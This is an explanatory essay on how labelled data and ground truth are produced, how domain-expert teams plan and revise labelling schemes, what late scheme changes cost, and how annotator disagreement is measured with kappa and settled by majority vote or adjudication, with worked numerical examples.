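# How domain experts label data, and who holds power in annotation work

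## Labels, ground truth and the people who supply them

Data labelling, or annotation, is the work of attaching labels to records, such as photographs, medical scans, contracts or messages, so that a machine learning model can be trained or tested on them. A label may be a category, a score or a mark. For instance, a program that finds tumours in scans has usually learned from scans on which doctors had marked the tumours. Some people label as part of a professional job, some work for companies that sell labelled data, and some take small paid tasks on internet platforms. Researchers who study annotation ask how people choose a label for each record, and who has the authority to settle what the labels mean.

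### How a label reaches a model

Suppose a company wants software that sorts customers' messages into billing, delivery and other. Staff read 1,000 old messages and label each one. Engineers use 800 of them to train a model. The training program compares the model's prediction for each message with the label, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a matching prediction more likely next time. After many passes through the messages, the model has learned which words go with which label. The engineers then test it on the other 200 messages without giving it their labels. Its accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the labels.

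So the same labelling work supplies both the training data and the test data. Now suppose the staff filed every request for a refund on a late parcel under "billing", although the company wants such requests at the delivery desk, and suppose these make up a tenth of all messages. The model learns the mistake from about 80 training examples and repeats it on 20 test messages, whose labels contain the same mistake. If it gets everything else right, it scores 200 out of 200. A rival model that sent all 200 messages to the right desk would score 180, or 90%. The worse model would therefore rank first, and nobody could detect the error from the scores alone.

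Random labeling errors are less dangerous than consistent ones. If tired staff mislabel 5% of the messages at random, the errors have no pattern for the model to learn, and a large training set mostly cancels them out. They still distort the test, because a model that sorted every message correctly would score only about 95%, and the engineers might spend weeks trying to fix the other 5%. Consistent errors arise when a project's instructions are wrong or a whole team shares a mistaken assumption.

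Engineers call the labels that a project treats as correct its ground truth, or sometimes its "gold standard". Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, use both terms for the known properties in a training set. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it could mean a direct measurement at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of data gathered from a distance. In machine learning the term has a weaker sense, information that developers assume to be true. In the message example, the ground truth is the full set of 1,000 labels, including the late-parcel mistake. Högberg and colleagues also argue that people construct every ground truth, even one based on instrument measurements.

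A labelling scheme is the list of permitted labels together with the rules for applying them. The company's scheme has three labels and should have a rule about refunds. Changing the scheme can greatly change a model's accuracy even when the records stay the same. Högberg and colleagues recount a case in which investigators trained a model to classify the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. They then assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser classes, trained again, and got 92%. Part of that gain comes from the task being easier, since a random guess is right about 7% of the time among 14 equally common types and 20% of the time among 5. Which scheme is better depends on the use. Planners choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, may need a distinction that the coarser scheme omits.

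Labels matter for systems that generate text or images as well as for those that classify, and they need not be categories. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses image generators as its example and calls generative AI "thoroughly dependent on ground truths". The dependence is easier to see in language models, where developers ask people to judge the model's answers and then train it towards the answers people prefer. Högberg and colleagues cite 2022 work that used 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 in this way. The contractors' preferences were the labels and served as the ground truth, though the developers warned that the group did not represent everyone the model would affect.

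### Who orders labels and who attaches them

The client is the person or organisation that orders the labelled data and sets its requirements. An annotator is anyone who does the labelling, whatever their training or contract. A domain expert is someone with the training in a field, such as medicine or law, needed to label that field's records. Most adults can tell a complaint about a bill from one about a parcel, but spotting a malignant tumour on a scan takes a specialist, and a wrong answer can hurt someone.

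Experts supply labels for testing models as well as for training them. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine learning researchers define "expert", counted 39 publications in which experts or non-experts helped with data collection, typically by annotating or providing source data. In another 33, they took part in user studies or checked a model's predictions. In one of these, experts marked on ventilator waveforms where the machine and the patient were out of step, and their labels became the ground truth for testing an algorithm meant to detect the same mismatch. Experts also helped design algorithms in 43 publications, for example by choosing variables.

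Annotators fall into three groups according to where they stand in relation to the project.

- Experts inside a project label records as members or close partners of the team that will use them. A radiologist who works with a hospital's engineers is a typical case, and can usually ask those engineers what the labels are for.
- Employees of outsourcing firms label records that the firm's clients send in. They have managers, shifts and written instructions. Miceli (2022), in *Whose Truth?*, a dissertation on such firms, describes workers who are kept apart from the rest of the production chain.
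- Platform workers, whom researchers usually call crowdworkers, take small tasks that clients post online, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for example. They often know the client only as an account name.

These groups overlap. A firm can employ people with medical training, and some researchers label their own data. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* describes labellers ranging from hired crowdworkers to a paper's own authors. Readers also can't always find out which group did the work. Geiger and colleagues examined machine learning papers that used Twitter data. Among those with a new human-labelled training set, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were and 55% gave their number, according to the summary in a follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021).

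### Why crowdworkers came first

For years, many studies examined how crowdworkers apply labels, but few looked at domain experts. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), by Michael Muller and colleagues at IBM Research, starts from this imbalance.

Access probably explains much of it. A researcher with a modest budget can post a task on a platform, vary the instructions, and soon have hundreds of labels to compare. Companies are harder to enter. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, report that they signed non-disclosure agreements before starting fieldwork at annotation firms, and chose this type of firm partly because such firms responded most openly. Expert teams often handle patients' records or a client's confidential files, which makes entry harder still.

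The questions engineers asked also led them to study platforms. Muller and Strohmayer (2022) observe in *Forgetting Practices in the Data Sciences* that traditional accounts of machine learning treat annotators as a type of sensor, as if a person could give an infallible reading of the world. Researchers who think this way will mostly want to study noise, and will start with platform workers, whose labels are cheap and of unknown quality. They will see little need to study experts' labels, which they use as the standard for checking everyone else's. This explanation of their motives is an inference, but it fits Miceli and colleagues' finding that earlier research on annotation had largely looked for the source of biased labels in individual annotators' subjectivity.

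### Five degrees of intervention

Muller's group came to labelling through its research on the daily work of data science in companies, much of which takes place before any model exists. For a study published in 2019, the group interviewed 21 data science professionals. The interviewees described developing an intuitive sense of their data and actively shaping it, whereas textbooks described unambiguous data passing through regular steps. The researchers arranged these practices into five approaches, ordered by how much people intervene: data as given, as captured, as curated, as designed and as created. Muller and Strohmayer later discussed cases that fit this scale well, although they sorted them by project stage.

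"Data as given" are data that a team finds and accepts. The company in the example opens its archive and takes the messages as they are. Somebody still had to find the archive and decide that the messages, and not the phone calls, were the data.

Captured data depends on people's decisions about what to record and how. Muller and Strohmayer mention teams that move from surveys to videos to mobile phone records as a project's needs change. A team that switches between surveys and phone records to save money also changes what it measures, because survey answers are what people chose to tell, while phone records are traces they left behind.

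Curation means selecting within a dataset, typically by removing outliers, the records with extreme values. Suppose an analyst deletes households whose income is far below the rest. Muller and Strohmayer warn that this kind of rule could remove most or all of the disabled people in the data. The reason for deleting the records is usually lost too.

People design data when they compute new values from old ones, a step that practitioners call feature engineering. Muller and Strohmayer give the example of measuring work history as weeks of employment divided by weeks of life. A 25-year-old who has worked for five years has been employed for 260 of 1,300 weeks, or 20%. If the analyst counts only the weeks since age 18, the share becomes 260 of 364, or 71%. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but an analyst who uses the second assumes that nobody works before 18, and a model that receives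 only the percentage has no access to that assumption.

Created data did not exist until a person supplied them. The messages in the company's archive have no field for their type. A member of staff reads a message, decides its type and writes "billing", adding a value to the archive that did not come from a customer or an instrument.

Labelling belongs near this end of the scale because the only way to check a doubtful label is for someone, either the original labeller or another person, to read the message again and make a second judgement. An analyst who regrets deleting an outlier can go back to the original file, if someone kept it, and can recompute a doubtful percentage from its two numbers.

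Labels sit near the human-made end of the scale, but not all the way at it, because some are closer to captured data. A bank that wants to predict which loans will fail can take its labels from its own repayment records. Even labels tied to instruments can depend on a human rule, however. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars in which "fresh" meant that the image collection held one picture of the spot without the crater and a later one with it. A new crater with no earlier picture therefore did not count as fresh. The scale measures how much of a value comes from people, and so how much one needs to know about those people and their circumstances to interpret it. It does not rank data from good to bad, since a careful specialist's label may be far more useful than an archive that nobody has examined.

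### Which researchers studied which annotators

The 2019 interviews covered data science in general. The same group then surveyed 183 IBM employees between January and April 2019 to find out who takes part. *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (Zhang, Muller and Wang, 2020) reports that domain experts were active at every stage, from the first plan to the presentation of results, and were more engaged than managers in the technical middle stages. Of the experts, 87% reported collaborating with others, which was high but still the lowest rate among five roles. The respondents were volunteers from one company's chat channels on data science, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. None of the survey's six project stages was labelling, so the results show that experts take part in projects but not how they label data.

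In a 2021 study of labelling teams with domain experts, Muller and colleagues distinguished principled, iterative and improvisational ways of designing a ground truth. Their evidence is about people whose knowledge the project needs.

The main fieldwork on power in annotation firms, by Miceli and colleagues, covers annotators who label images to clients' specifications rather than domain experts. The researchers spent several weeks at two firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. They argue that clients and managers largely impose the meanings of the labels on annotators. They draw on Muller's 2019 study for the idea that how deeply interpretation enters the data depends on how much people intervene, but they also ask whose interpretation it is.

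The researchers chose firms over platforms because they expected a clear hierarchy to make it easier to trace a labelling decision to a particular person. Both firms recruited from poor and vulnerable populations, where the researchers expected the tensions to be sharper. These choices make the two firms good places to study how instructions pass down a hierarchy, but a weak basis for estimating how often the same thing happens to a radiologist on a hospital's own team.

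## How teams of domain experts plan, revise and improvise labels

A radiologist who labels scans on a hospital's own team often also has a say in which labels exist, what each one covers and what to do with a scan that fits none of them. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller and colleagues asked what labelling is like when a team needs domain experts, how the members organise the work, and what problems arise with the quality of the labels. They found three patterns, principled, iterative and improvisational design, which differ in when a team changes its labelling scheme and whether it planned for the change.

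### The interviews and the method

*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence comes from interviews with fifteen data scientists. Muller and colleagues call the result a "grounded account", and their reference list includes the standard handbooks of grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories from interviews instead of testing an existing hypothesis. A researcher using it tags passages in each transcript with short descriptions called codes, compares passages that share a code, and merges the codes into broader categories. The researcher then conducts more interviews to fill in thin categories, and stops when they add nothing new. In an invented example, the codes "client changed the list" and "new label added overnight" might be merged into a category called "improvisation".

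The word "design" in the patterns' names comes from the group's scale of human intervention in data. A team that designs its ground truth could have designed it differently. Muller and Strohmayer later quoted a description of ground truth as "a worthwhile social accomplishment".

### Principled design

In principled design, a team agrees on the labels and writes guidelines for applying them before it labels anything. The team doesn't plan to change this scheme later, so a label should mean the same thing in the first week as in the last, and a new annotator can join halfway by reading the guidelines. As long as the scheme doesn't need to change, the team never has to go back to finished records.

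A team may take its first labelling guidelines from the experts' profession. For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 members of medical imaging teams at Google Health. One team was building a model to rate the risk of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, and based its first guidelines on recommendations by the American Academy of Ophthalmology. The team could not simply adopt those recommendations as its labelling scheme, because the annotators had only a picture of the retina. An eye doctor who assesses glaucoma risk normally knows the patient's age, family history and eye pressure, and can look up earlier visits. A clinical specialist on one of the eye teams said that a diagnosis from so little information would be "clinically unacceptable" in practice, and recalled an expert who described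 diagnosing glaucoma as "I know it when I see it". A team that writes its scheme in advance has to turn that kind of skill into explicit rules about visible features, for a task the experts have never done in quite that form.

Planned schemes can therefore fail without the planners noticing. A manager on a pathology team told Freeman and colleagues that half the annotators had read one question one way and half another, and said, "At least half of our data set was useless." Every annotator had presumably given a permitted answer, so the labels would not have looked odd. The manager learned to test the guidelines before opening a whole job for labelling.

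A fixed scheme also works only if people read it. *Ground Truth Or Dare* (Zając, Avlona and colleagues, 2023) examined how three health technology organisations created datasets, and Zając included the study in a doctoral thesis, *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI* (2024). One organisation was developing software to sort chest X-rays by urgency. The organisation gave its radiologists written guidelines and a brief introduction, but some opened the guidelines only when in doubt, and one skipped a part because the software worked "right out of the box". They relied on their own understanding of the terms, so their labels often diverged.

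### Iterative design

An iterative team expects its first labeling scheme to contain errors and plans to find and correct them. It usually revises the scheme when annotators handle the same record or question differently.

The Google Health teams did most of their planning and revising before each large job. An engineer and a clinical specialist drafted the questions and guidelines. The engineer knew what form of label the model needed, and the specialist usually had a background similar to that of the future annotators. A small group of trusted annotators tried out the drafts, and the pair reworded anything that proved ambiguous. The team then trained a larger pool of doctors, tested whether they could follow the guidelines, and opened the job.

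Small revisions to the instructions can affect the labels. A radiology specialist told Freeman and colleagues that asking annotators how confident they are that a condition may be present can add noise, and that asking whether they can rule it out works better if the team wants to miss as few cases as possible. The guidelines also told annotators what sort of clinic to imagine, because teams often add extra images of rare diseases to a collection. A doctor who keeps finding a rare disease may begin to doubt correct diagnoses and mark fewer of them.

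In the chest X-ray project, by contrast, radiologists trying out the scheme reported too many findings, and the radiologist who reviewed the trial found no images marked "normal". A senior colleague attributed this to people expecting the images in a labelling job to contain diseases. Alternatively, the radiologists may have forgotten the "normal" button because the screen drew attention to the other labels. The team caught the problem before it could spread through the dataset.

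Teams lose less work when they find flaws in a labelling scheme early. Suppose three experts each spend two minutes on every image. If they find a flaw after a pilot of 50 images, they lose 5 hours of work, compared with 1,000 hours if they find it after 10,000 images. A pilot is small enough that the team can discard its labels, so it doesn't have to decide what to do with records labelled under the old scheme.

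Iteration also brings in people who were left out of the first draft. The X-ray team based its first scheme on data from one northern European country, although it intended the software for other countries too. The scheme covered locally common conditions but missed some that matter in those other countries. Radiologists from an East African country then gave feedback, and the discussions turned to findings such as "aortic unfolding", which one engineer remembered from that country's reports. The team also ran into the word "infiltrate", which the northern European radiologists used more or less as a synonym for "consolidation", and perhaps more broadly. A doctor elsewhere might have taken it to mean something else.

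A team can revise its labeling scheme only within the limits of its data. In the same project, the data scientists had negotiated to collect the images they believed would be enough. They received X-rays and the linked reports, but privacy rules had removed the information needed to put a patient's images in order of time. By the time the medical experts explained that important information was missing, it was too late to get it. Annotators could not judge whether a shadow had grown since the last visit, however the labels were worded.

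Iterative design, as Muller and colleagues use the term, need not end with the pilot. Guerdan and colleagues describe it as leaving room for refinement throughout the labelling. A team that keeps refining its scheme needs a rule for older labels. For instance, it could record the scheme's version number with each label and set a date for the experts to revisit the affected records. The four Google Health teams put most of their effort in before launch. Afterwards, one monitored its annotators automatically and the others relied on spot checks, so a flaw missed in the pilot had a fair chance of remaining.

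### Improvisational design

Improvisational teams change their labels or procedures suddenly and without planning to. For example, an expert may make up a label for a kind of record that nobody foresaw, or the team may drop the second reading of each record because a deadline has been moved earlier.

Iterative and improvising teams both end up with a labelling scheme different from the one they started with. But an iterative team has set aside time for revision and has some idea of who approves a change and what happens to the old labels. An improvising team has to work these things out on the spot, and may never deal with the old labels.

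Clients cause some of the most awkward changes. Muller has since written that clients sometimes imposed requirements after a team had created a complete set of labels. By then the experts may have gone back to their ordinary jobs. The client may still have a good reason, because people often discover what they want from a classification only when they see one in use. A manager watching a demonstration, for example, may notice for the first time that two kinds of case need different treatment.

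Experts also improvise when the labeling scheme stays fixed. The X-ray project asked its radiologists to rate a patient's general state on a three-value scale from a single chest X-ray, so that the software could later put urgent cases first. Radiologists do not use such a rating in their daily work. One of them decided to assume the worst possible situation, while another described the ratings as "mostly a gut feeling". A senior radiologist, who had no background information about the patients, said, "I have to create something about the patient myself". This is not quite improvisational design, because the scheme did not change, but it does similar damage. The same rating can stand for a worst-case assumption in one record and a hunch in the next, and a model trained on the ratings cannot distinguish the two.

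### What a late change costs

In a hypothetical example, support specialists at a software company are labelling 2,000 customer tickets to train a model that will send new tickets to the right office. They have labelled 1,200 so far, 400 of them as "billing". The client then announces that a separate office will handle refunds, so "billing" must become two labels, "wrong charge" and "refund request".

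Suppose that 70% of billing tickets concern wrong charges and 30% concern refunds, although nobody has counted them yet. If billing tickets are as common among the remaining 800 tickets as among the first 1,200, there will be about 267 more. The specialists will label those under the new scheme, but they still have to decide what to do with the 400 billing tickets they have already labeled. The table shows how many tickets each label would have in the finished set under three choices.

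| What the team does with the 400 old tickets | Extra time for each expert | "Billing" | "Wrong charge" | "Refund request" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and relabels them | 3.3 hours | 0 | 467 | 200 |
| Leaves the old label | None | 400 | 187 | 80 |
| Guesses that all are "wrong charge" | None | 0 | 587 | 80 |

Relabelling takes 30 seconds a ticket, or 3.3 hours for each expert who reads all 400. If three experts read every ticket, the team pays for 10 hours of work. The model gets correct examples of both new labels. This estimate assumes that all the refund requests were under the old "billing" label. If the specialists filed some under "delivery", any of the 1,200 finished tickets might be a refund request, and each expert would need 10 hours to reread them all.

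Leaving the old labels in place does the most damage here. Of the 200 refund requests in the finished set, 120 are still labeled "billing" and 80 are labeled "refund request". These tickets are very similar, so a model that picks the most likely label will answer "billing", which the client has just abolished. The engineers could delete the 400 tickets instead, but then the model would have only 80 refund requests to learn from. Billing matters of both kinds would also fall from a third of the training tickets to a sixth, so the model would tend to predict them too rarely.

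The team could also guess. If it moves all 400 tickets to "wrong charge", it gets 280 right and 120 wrong. The model will then usually send refund requests to the wrong office, and the test may partly hide the problem. Suppose the engineers pick their test tickets at random from the finished set, and the model labels every billing ticket "wrong charge". On the billing tickets in the test, it will match about 88% of the team's labels, but only 70% of its answers will be correct.

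A more careful guess might use a keyword, so that any old ticket containing the word "refund" is labeled a refund request. If this rule is right for 90% of the 400 tickets, the 40 errors follow a pattern. Tickets that say "I want my money back" get the wrong label, and the model learns to look for the keyword. The team can check the rule quickly, since an expert can read 50 random tickets in 25 minutes. If 5 are mislabeled, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 22%. That means between about 13 and 87 bad labels, and the client might accept 13 but not 87.

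Merging labels is easier than splitting them. If the client had merged two labels, the team could have converted every old label exactly, in seconds. This gives teams a reason to start with finer labels than the client asked for, although finer labels take longer to apply and experts tend to disagree about them more.

Thirty seconds a ticket is also very little time by the standards of expert work. A developer interviewed in Högberg's *This ground truth is muddy anyway* had recruited neurologists to paint each region of the brain onto every slice of a scan, which could take a whole day per brain. If somebody redrew the boundaries between regions after 30 brains, relabelling could take up to 30 working days, and the team would be much more tempted to guess how the old labels map to the new ones.

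### How much fifteen interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to establish that a practice exists. If people who work on labelling projects describe clients who changed the labels late, then some clients do this, and it isn't safe to assume that expert labels always come from a list the experts agreed on beforehand.

Fifteen interviews will probably reveal common patterns in how expert teams label data, but they may well miss rare ones and can hardly measure how often teams improvise. If a fifth of all expert teams improvise, the chance that a random sample of 15 teams would include none of them is 0.8 to the power of 15, or about 3.5%. For a practice found in only one team in twenty, the chance of missing it would be 46%. Even if 5 of 15 randomly chosen teams had improvised, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 12% to 62%. The real uncertainty is larger because interview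 studies seldom draw random samples, and two interviewees from the same project provide less information than two from separate teams.

Muller's group also worked inside IBM. Large technology companies have paying clients, colleagues who can spend a day labelling, and engineers who can build the software. A hospital or a small charity may have none of these. Some of the same researchers were building labelling tools at the time, which gave them good access to the problem and perhaps made them more likely to notice troubles that software could fix. If the interviewees were all data scientists, as Guerdan and colleagues describe them, the study would include fewer complaints from doctors or lawyers who had to redo a week's labels.

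It is also unclear whether the three patterns are kinds of team or things that one team does at different times. Zając and colleagues summarise the finding as improvised and iterative adjustments to a principled process, which favours the second reading. That reading also fits the ticket example, in which the specialists began with a fixed list, might have revised it after a pilot, and improvised when the client split a label. If so, it is more useful for a manager to ask how much of the inevitable change the team can move to the start of the project, when it takes the least work, than to ask which pattern is best.

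### Is improvisation a fault?

The argument against improvisation rests mostly on the arithmetic in the ticket example. After sudden changes, the same label can mean different things in different parts of the dataset, and a team under pressure is likely to choose whichever repair takes no time.

Guerdan and colleagues give the strongest evidence on the other side. They interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they choose a target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. The interviewees wanted to predict things nobody can observe directly, such as the "authenticity" of a student's writing or a patient's "healthcare need", so they had to make do with the data they had. For instance, they used the cost of a patient's care to stand for need. The researchers call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making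 things out of whatever materials are at hand.

The interviewees' improvisation followed a pattern. They tried a target and judged it by five criteria: whether it measured the right thing, how simple it was, how well a model could predict it, whether it would carry over to other settings, and what resources it required. If it failed, they replaced it, combined several outcomes into one, or sometimes gave up the project. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many proposed remedies for bad measurement assume a top-down plan and enough money to collect whatever data the plan needs, which these data scientists did not have. They also cite an eighteen-month study by Passi and Barocas of a corporate data science team that kept reformulating its prediction task as it learned what data were available.

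This defence only partly applies to labelling. Swapping one existing column of data for another takes a data scientist some computing time, but a team that changes its labelling scheme must either use its experts' hours to relabel the data or skip the relabelling and damage the dataset. The criteria also have a weakness. If data scientists may drop a target because a model predicts it poorly, they can raise their accuracy by moving to an easier question that may not be the one their organisation needed answered. Guerdan and colleagues themselves note that many flaws in data science projects trace back to the choice of target.

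Still, experts learn things while labelling that they could not have known before. Nobody can list every kind of ticket before reading some, and a radiologist may not realise that a three-value rating of general health makes no sense until they see the first image. Högberg and colleagues describe constructing a ground truth as aligning the engineer's need for categories that a model can use with the expert's understanding of the field. This process is very likely to change someone's mind at some point. A team that refused all changes would keep its labels consistent but might train a model to make a distinction that its own experts now thought was wrong.

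Changing a labeling scheme is often sound, whether the reason comes from the records or from the client's plans. The mistake is usually in how the old labels are handled. In the ticket example, the client's request was sensible, and the harm came from skipping the repair of the old labels, which would have taken each expert 3.3 hours.

### Later studies of medical teams

Medicine offers the best check on the IBM findings, because several researchers have since studied expert labelling there. Zając and colleagues drew on 46 medical professionals, data scientists and designers, and on about 50 hours of observation. They studied the X-ray project, a large company that made diagnostic tools for cancer imaging, and a start-up that matched patients with clinical trials. They followed the X-ray project from May 2021 to February 2023 and attended fifteen of its working group's meetings. Some of them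 also designed its labelling software, so they were partly studying their own work, but they could watch people make decisions instead of relying on anyone's memory.

They also used grounded theory, reducing 850 initial codes to five factors that shape a dataset before anyone labels a record. Three come from outside the team: regulation, commercial pressure, and the places where people create and use the data. The other two come from inside it and are the different ways doctors and data scientists understand knowledge, and the practical limits of labelling, such as ordinary screens on which radiologists miss small changes.

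Much of this agrees with the account by Muller and colleagues. The X-ray team revised its scheme in rounds, and outsiders prompted some of the revisions. In one meeting, an engineer pointed out that a competitor's system separated consolidation from nodules and asked why the team's scheme did not. The ticket example involved the same kind of split, but there the prompt came from a client. The X-ray team was still designing its scheme, when splitting a label required little more than a discussion.

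Money also limited the number of labels in the X-ray project. Experienced radiologists are expensive, so the team capped the number of images they would label. Each label needs enough examples to be statistically useful, and every split divides the examples further, so the team had to cap the number of labels too. A small team may choose a coarse scheme simply because it cannot pay for a finer one. An engineer compared the project with a competitor that had 127 findings and more than 100 radiologists, who had labelled 800,000 images with three readings each.

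The match is looser on clients. A product owner at the large company said that its business priorities, which the dataset work had to follow, were strongly driven by "customer requests and customer demands". This confirms that customers influence what expert teams label, but it describes pressure at the planning stage. It therefore offers little independent support for the costliest kind of change in Muller's account, a demand that arrives after the experts have finished.

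Högberg studied 15 researchers and doctoral students who worked on medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. Several of them used labels that doctors had already recorded for other purposes. One, who worked with diagnosis codes, estimated that doctors used perhaps a hundred of the thousands available. Developers in that situation cannot revise the labeling scheme with the doctors, because the doctors applied it years ago while treating patients.

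Developers who inherit their labels can choose between sources. A researcher who worked on breast cancer risk preferred data from university hospitals, where the diagnoses were more likely to be right. The same team trusted the outcome five years after a screening more than the radiologist's reading on the day, because a cancer the radiologist missed would probably have become apparent by then. Another interviewee was willing to use artificial data because "this ground truth is muddy anyway". Principled, iterative and improvisational design all depend on a team making its own labels. Developers who inherit theirs can replace a bad ground truth or put up with it, but they can seldom ask the experts to correct it.

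## How expert disagreement is measured and settled

Two experts who follow the same labelling scheme will still label some records differently. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) cite an average agreement of 82.6% between two experts who divide sleep recordings into stages. In the glaucoma project that Freeman and colleagues studied, the doctors labelling one retina image chose all four risk levels between them. A team needs to know how often its experts disagree, and it usually has to settle the disagreements too, because most training programs expect one label per record.

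### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of records to which two annotators give the same label. This can mislead, because people also agree by luck. Two annotators who flipped coins to choose between "yes" and "no" would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, takes this luck into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

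A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Suppose two doctors at clinic A each read the same 100 scans and say whether they see a disease, and two doctors at clinic B do the same with 100 other scans.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 5 |
| Both say no | 40 | 85 |
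| Only the first says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

At clinic A, each doctor says yes to 50 of 100 scans, and the two doctors agree on 80. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of scans and both would say no to another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. At clinic B, each doctor says yes to only 10 of 100 scans, and the two agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

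The doctors at clinic B agree more often but have the lower kappa. Nearly all their agreement is about healthy patients, and two people who each say no nine times out of ten will mostly agree even without looking at the scans. They would agree 82% of the time by chance and actually agree 90% of the time, so they gain only 8 of the 18 percentage points available. They also often disagree about which scans show the disease. At least one of them saw it in 15 scans, but both saw it in only 5 of those, or a third. At clinic A, both doctors saw it in 40 of 60 such scans, or two thirds. The low kappa is a useful warning if the labels are meant to train a model that finds the disease.

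Kappa can also fall because a condition is rarer, even if the annotators are equally skilled. Suppose two doctors are each right about 89% of the time, on sick and healthy patients alike, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the patients are sick, the doctors agree on 80% of scans and their kappa is 0.60. If a tenth are sick, they still agree on 80%, but their kappa is 0.35. A higher kappa on a hospital ward than in a screening programme is therefore not enough to conclude that the ward has better doctors. Any fixed cut-off for a "good" kappa has the same problem, so publishing the counts as well is safer.

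Teams with more than two annotators use related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha can handle missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones.

### How medical-imaging teams use the scores

Several of the Google Health teams used agreement scores to find bad instructions, whereas crowdsourcing projects often use them to find bad workers. A manager on a dermatology team told Freeman and colleagues that the team calculated Krippendorff's alpha after each pilot. If the score fell short of a target, the team looked at the cases with the most disagreement, asked the annotators how they had understood them, rewrote the guidelines and tried again with the same number of questions. The team finalized the guidelines when the score reached the target.

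The finished guidelines ranged from two to 87 pages. In one task, doctors assessed 11 features of the optic nerve before judging the overall glaucoma risk, so that they would examine each feature and not rely on a first impression. Another team replaced the choice between "present" and "absent" with graded options because doctors were very uncomfortable making a yes-or-no decision from a single image.

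New annotators then labelled a small set of images with known answers. They saw their mistakes and the explanations immediately, and retook the test until they scored 100%. Expertise did not guarantee that annotators followed the guidelines. On one team labelling eye images, the best performer was an optometrist, not a glaucoma specialist. A clinical specialist on the team thought that experts tended to rely on intuition and disregard the instructions.

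This kind of training raises agreement partly by teaching everyone the same answers, which is useful if those answers are right. But a high alpha then mostly shows that the annotators follow the guidelines. If the guidelines put the line between low and high risk in the wrong place, well-trained doctors will agree with each other while mislabeling the same images. The team can detect that mistake only with outside evidence, such as a biopsy or the patient's later health.

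Accuracy scores can hide problems too. One team mixed images with known answers into the ordinary work, without telling the annotators which they were. The team noticed that one annotator was much faster than the others but not dramatically less accurate overall. This annotator's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they caught, was almost zero because they marked nearly everything as free of disease. The arithmetic is like that of clinic B. If 10 images in 100 show disease, someone who always answers "no" is 90% accurate, but their kappa against the answer key is 0. The team removed the annotator and deleted their labels. Freeman and colleagues point out that the other three teams, which relied on spot checks, could have had a similar annotator without knowing it.

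### Majority votes and third experts

Adjudication is any procedure for choosing a label when annotators disagree. The cheapest procedure is a majority vote, in which an odd number of experts label each record separately and the record gets the most common label. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Majority vote works much less well for signs that are easy to miss. If each of three experts notices a faint lesion only 40% of the time, at least two of them will notice it only 35% of the time, so the panel does worse than one expert working alone. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018) examined this kind of error in diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It measured the errors of single graders and of majority decisions against the consensus that retinal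 specialists reached through adjudication. Schaekermann and colleagues summarise the result as showing that discussion finds a larger share of real cases (higher recall) than majority vote. That makes sense if some signs are easy to overlook but hard to deny once a colleague has pointed them out.

Another option is to ask a third expert only about the disputed records. The organisers of the MIDOG challenge did this in 2021, when they ran a contest for programs that find dividing cells in images of breast tumours. Pathologists count dividing cells to judge how fast a tumour is growing. They often disagree, partly because other cells look similar and partly because they miss some dividing cells. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for 300 cases that deals with both problems.

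1. One pathologist searched an area of two square millimetres in each case and marked the dividing cells, along with about as many look-alikes.
2. The organisers trained a model on these marks and set it to report anything that might be a dividing cell. The same pathologist went through its finds, picked out the dividing cells missed the first time, and classed the vast majority as something else.
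3. A second pathologist sorted all the cells into the two classes without seeing the earlier labels. If the two agreed, their label became the ground truth.
4. A third pathologist, also without seeing the earlier labels, decided the remaining cells.

The three worked in different countries, had at least six years' experience each, and had agreed on common criteria beforehand.

When there are only two possible labels, the third expert has to side with one of the other two, so the outcome is the same as a majority vote among three experts who label everything, but it takes less time. If the first two agree on 80% of 1,000 cells, the third looks at only the other 200. Hiding the earlier labels keeps the later experts from deferring to the first. But nobody rechecks a cell that the first two misjudged in the same way. If two experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent,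 then out of 100 cells they will disagree on 18, agree correctly on 81 and agree wrongly on 1. Experts who trained from the same textbook probably share more mistakes than that.

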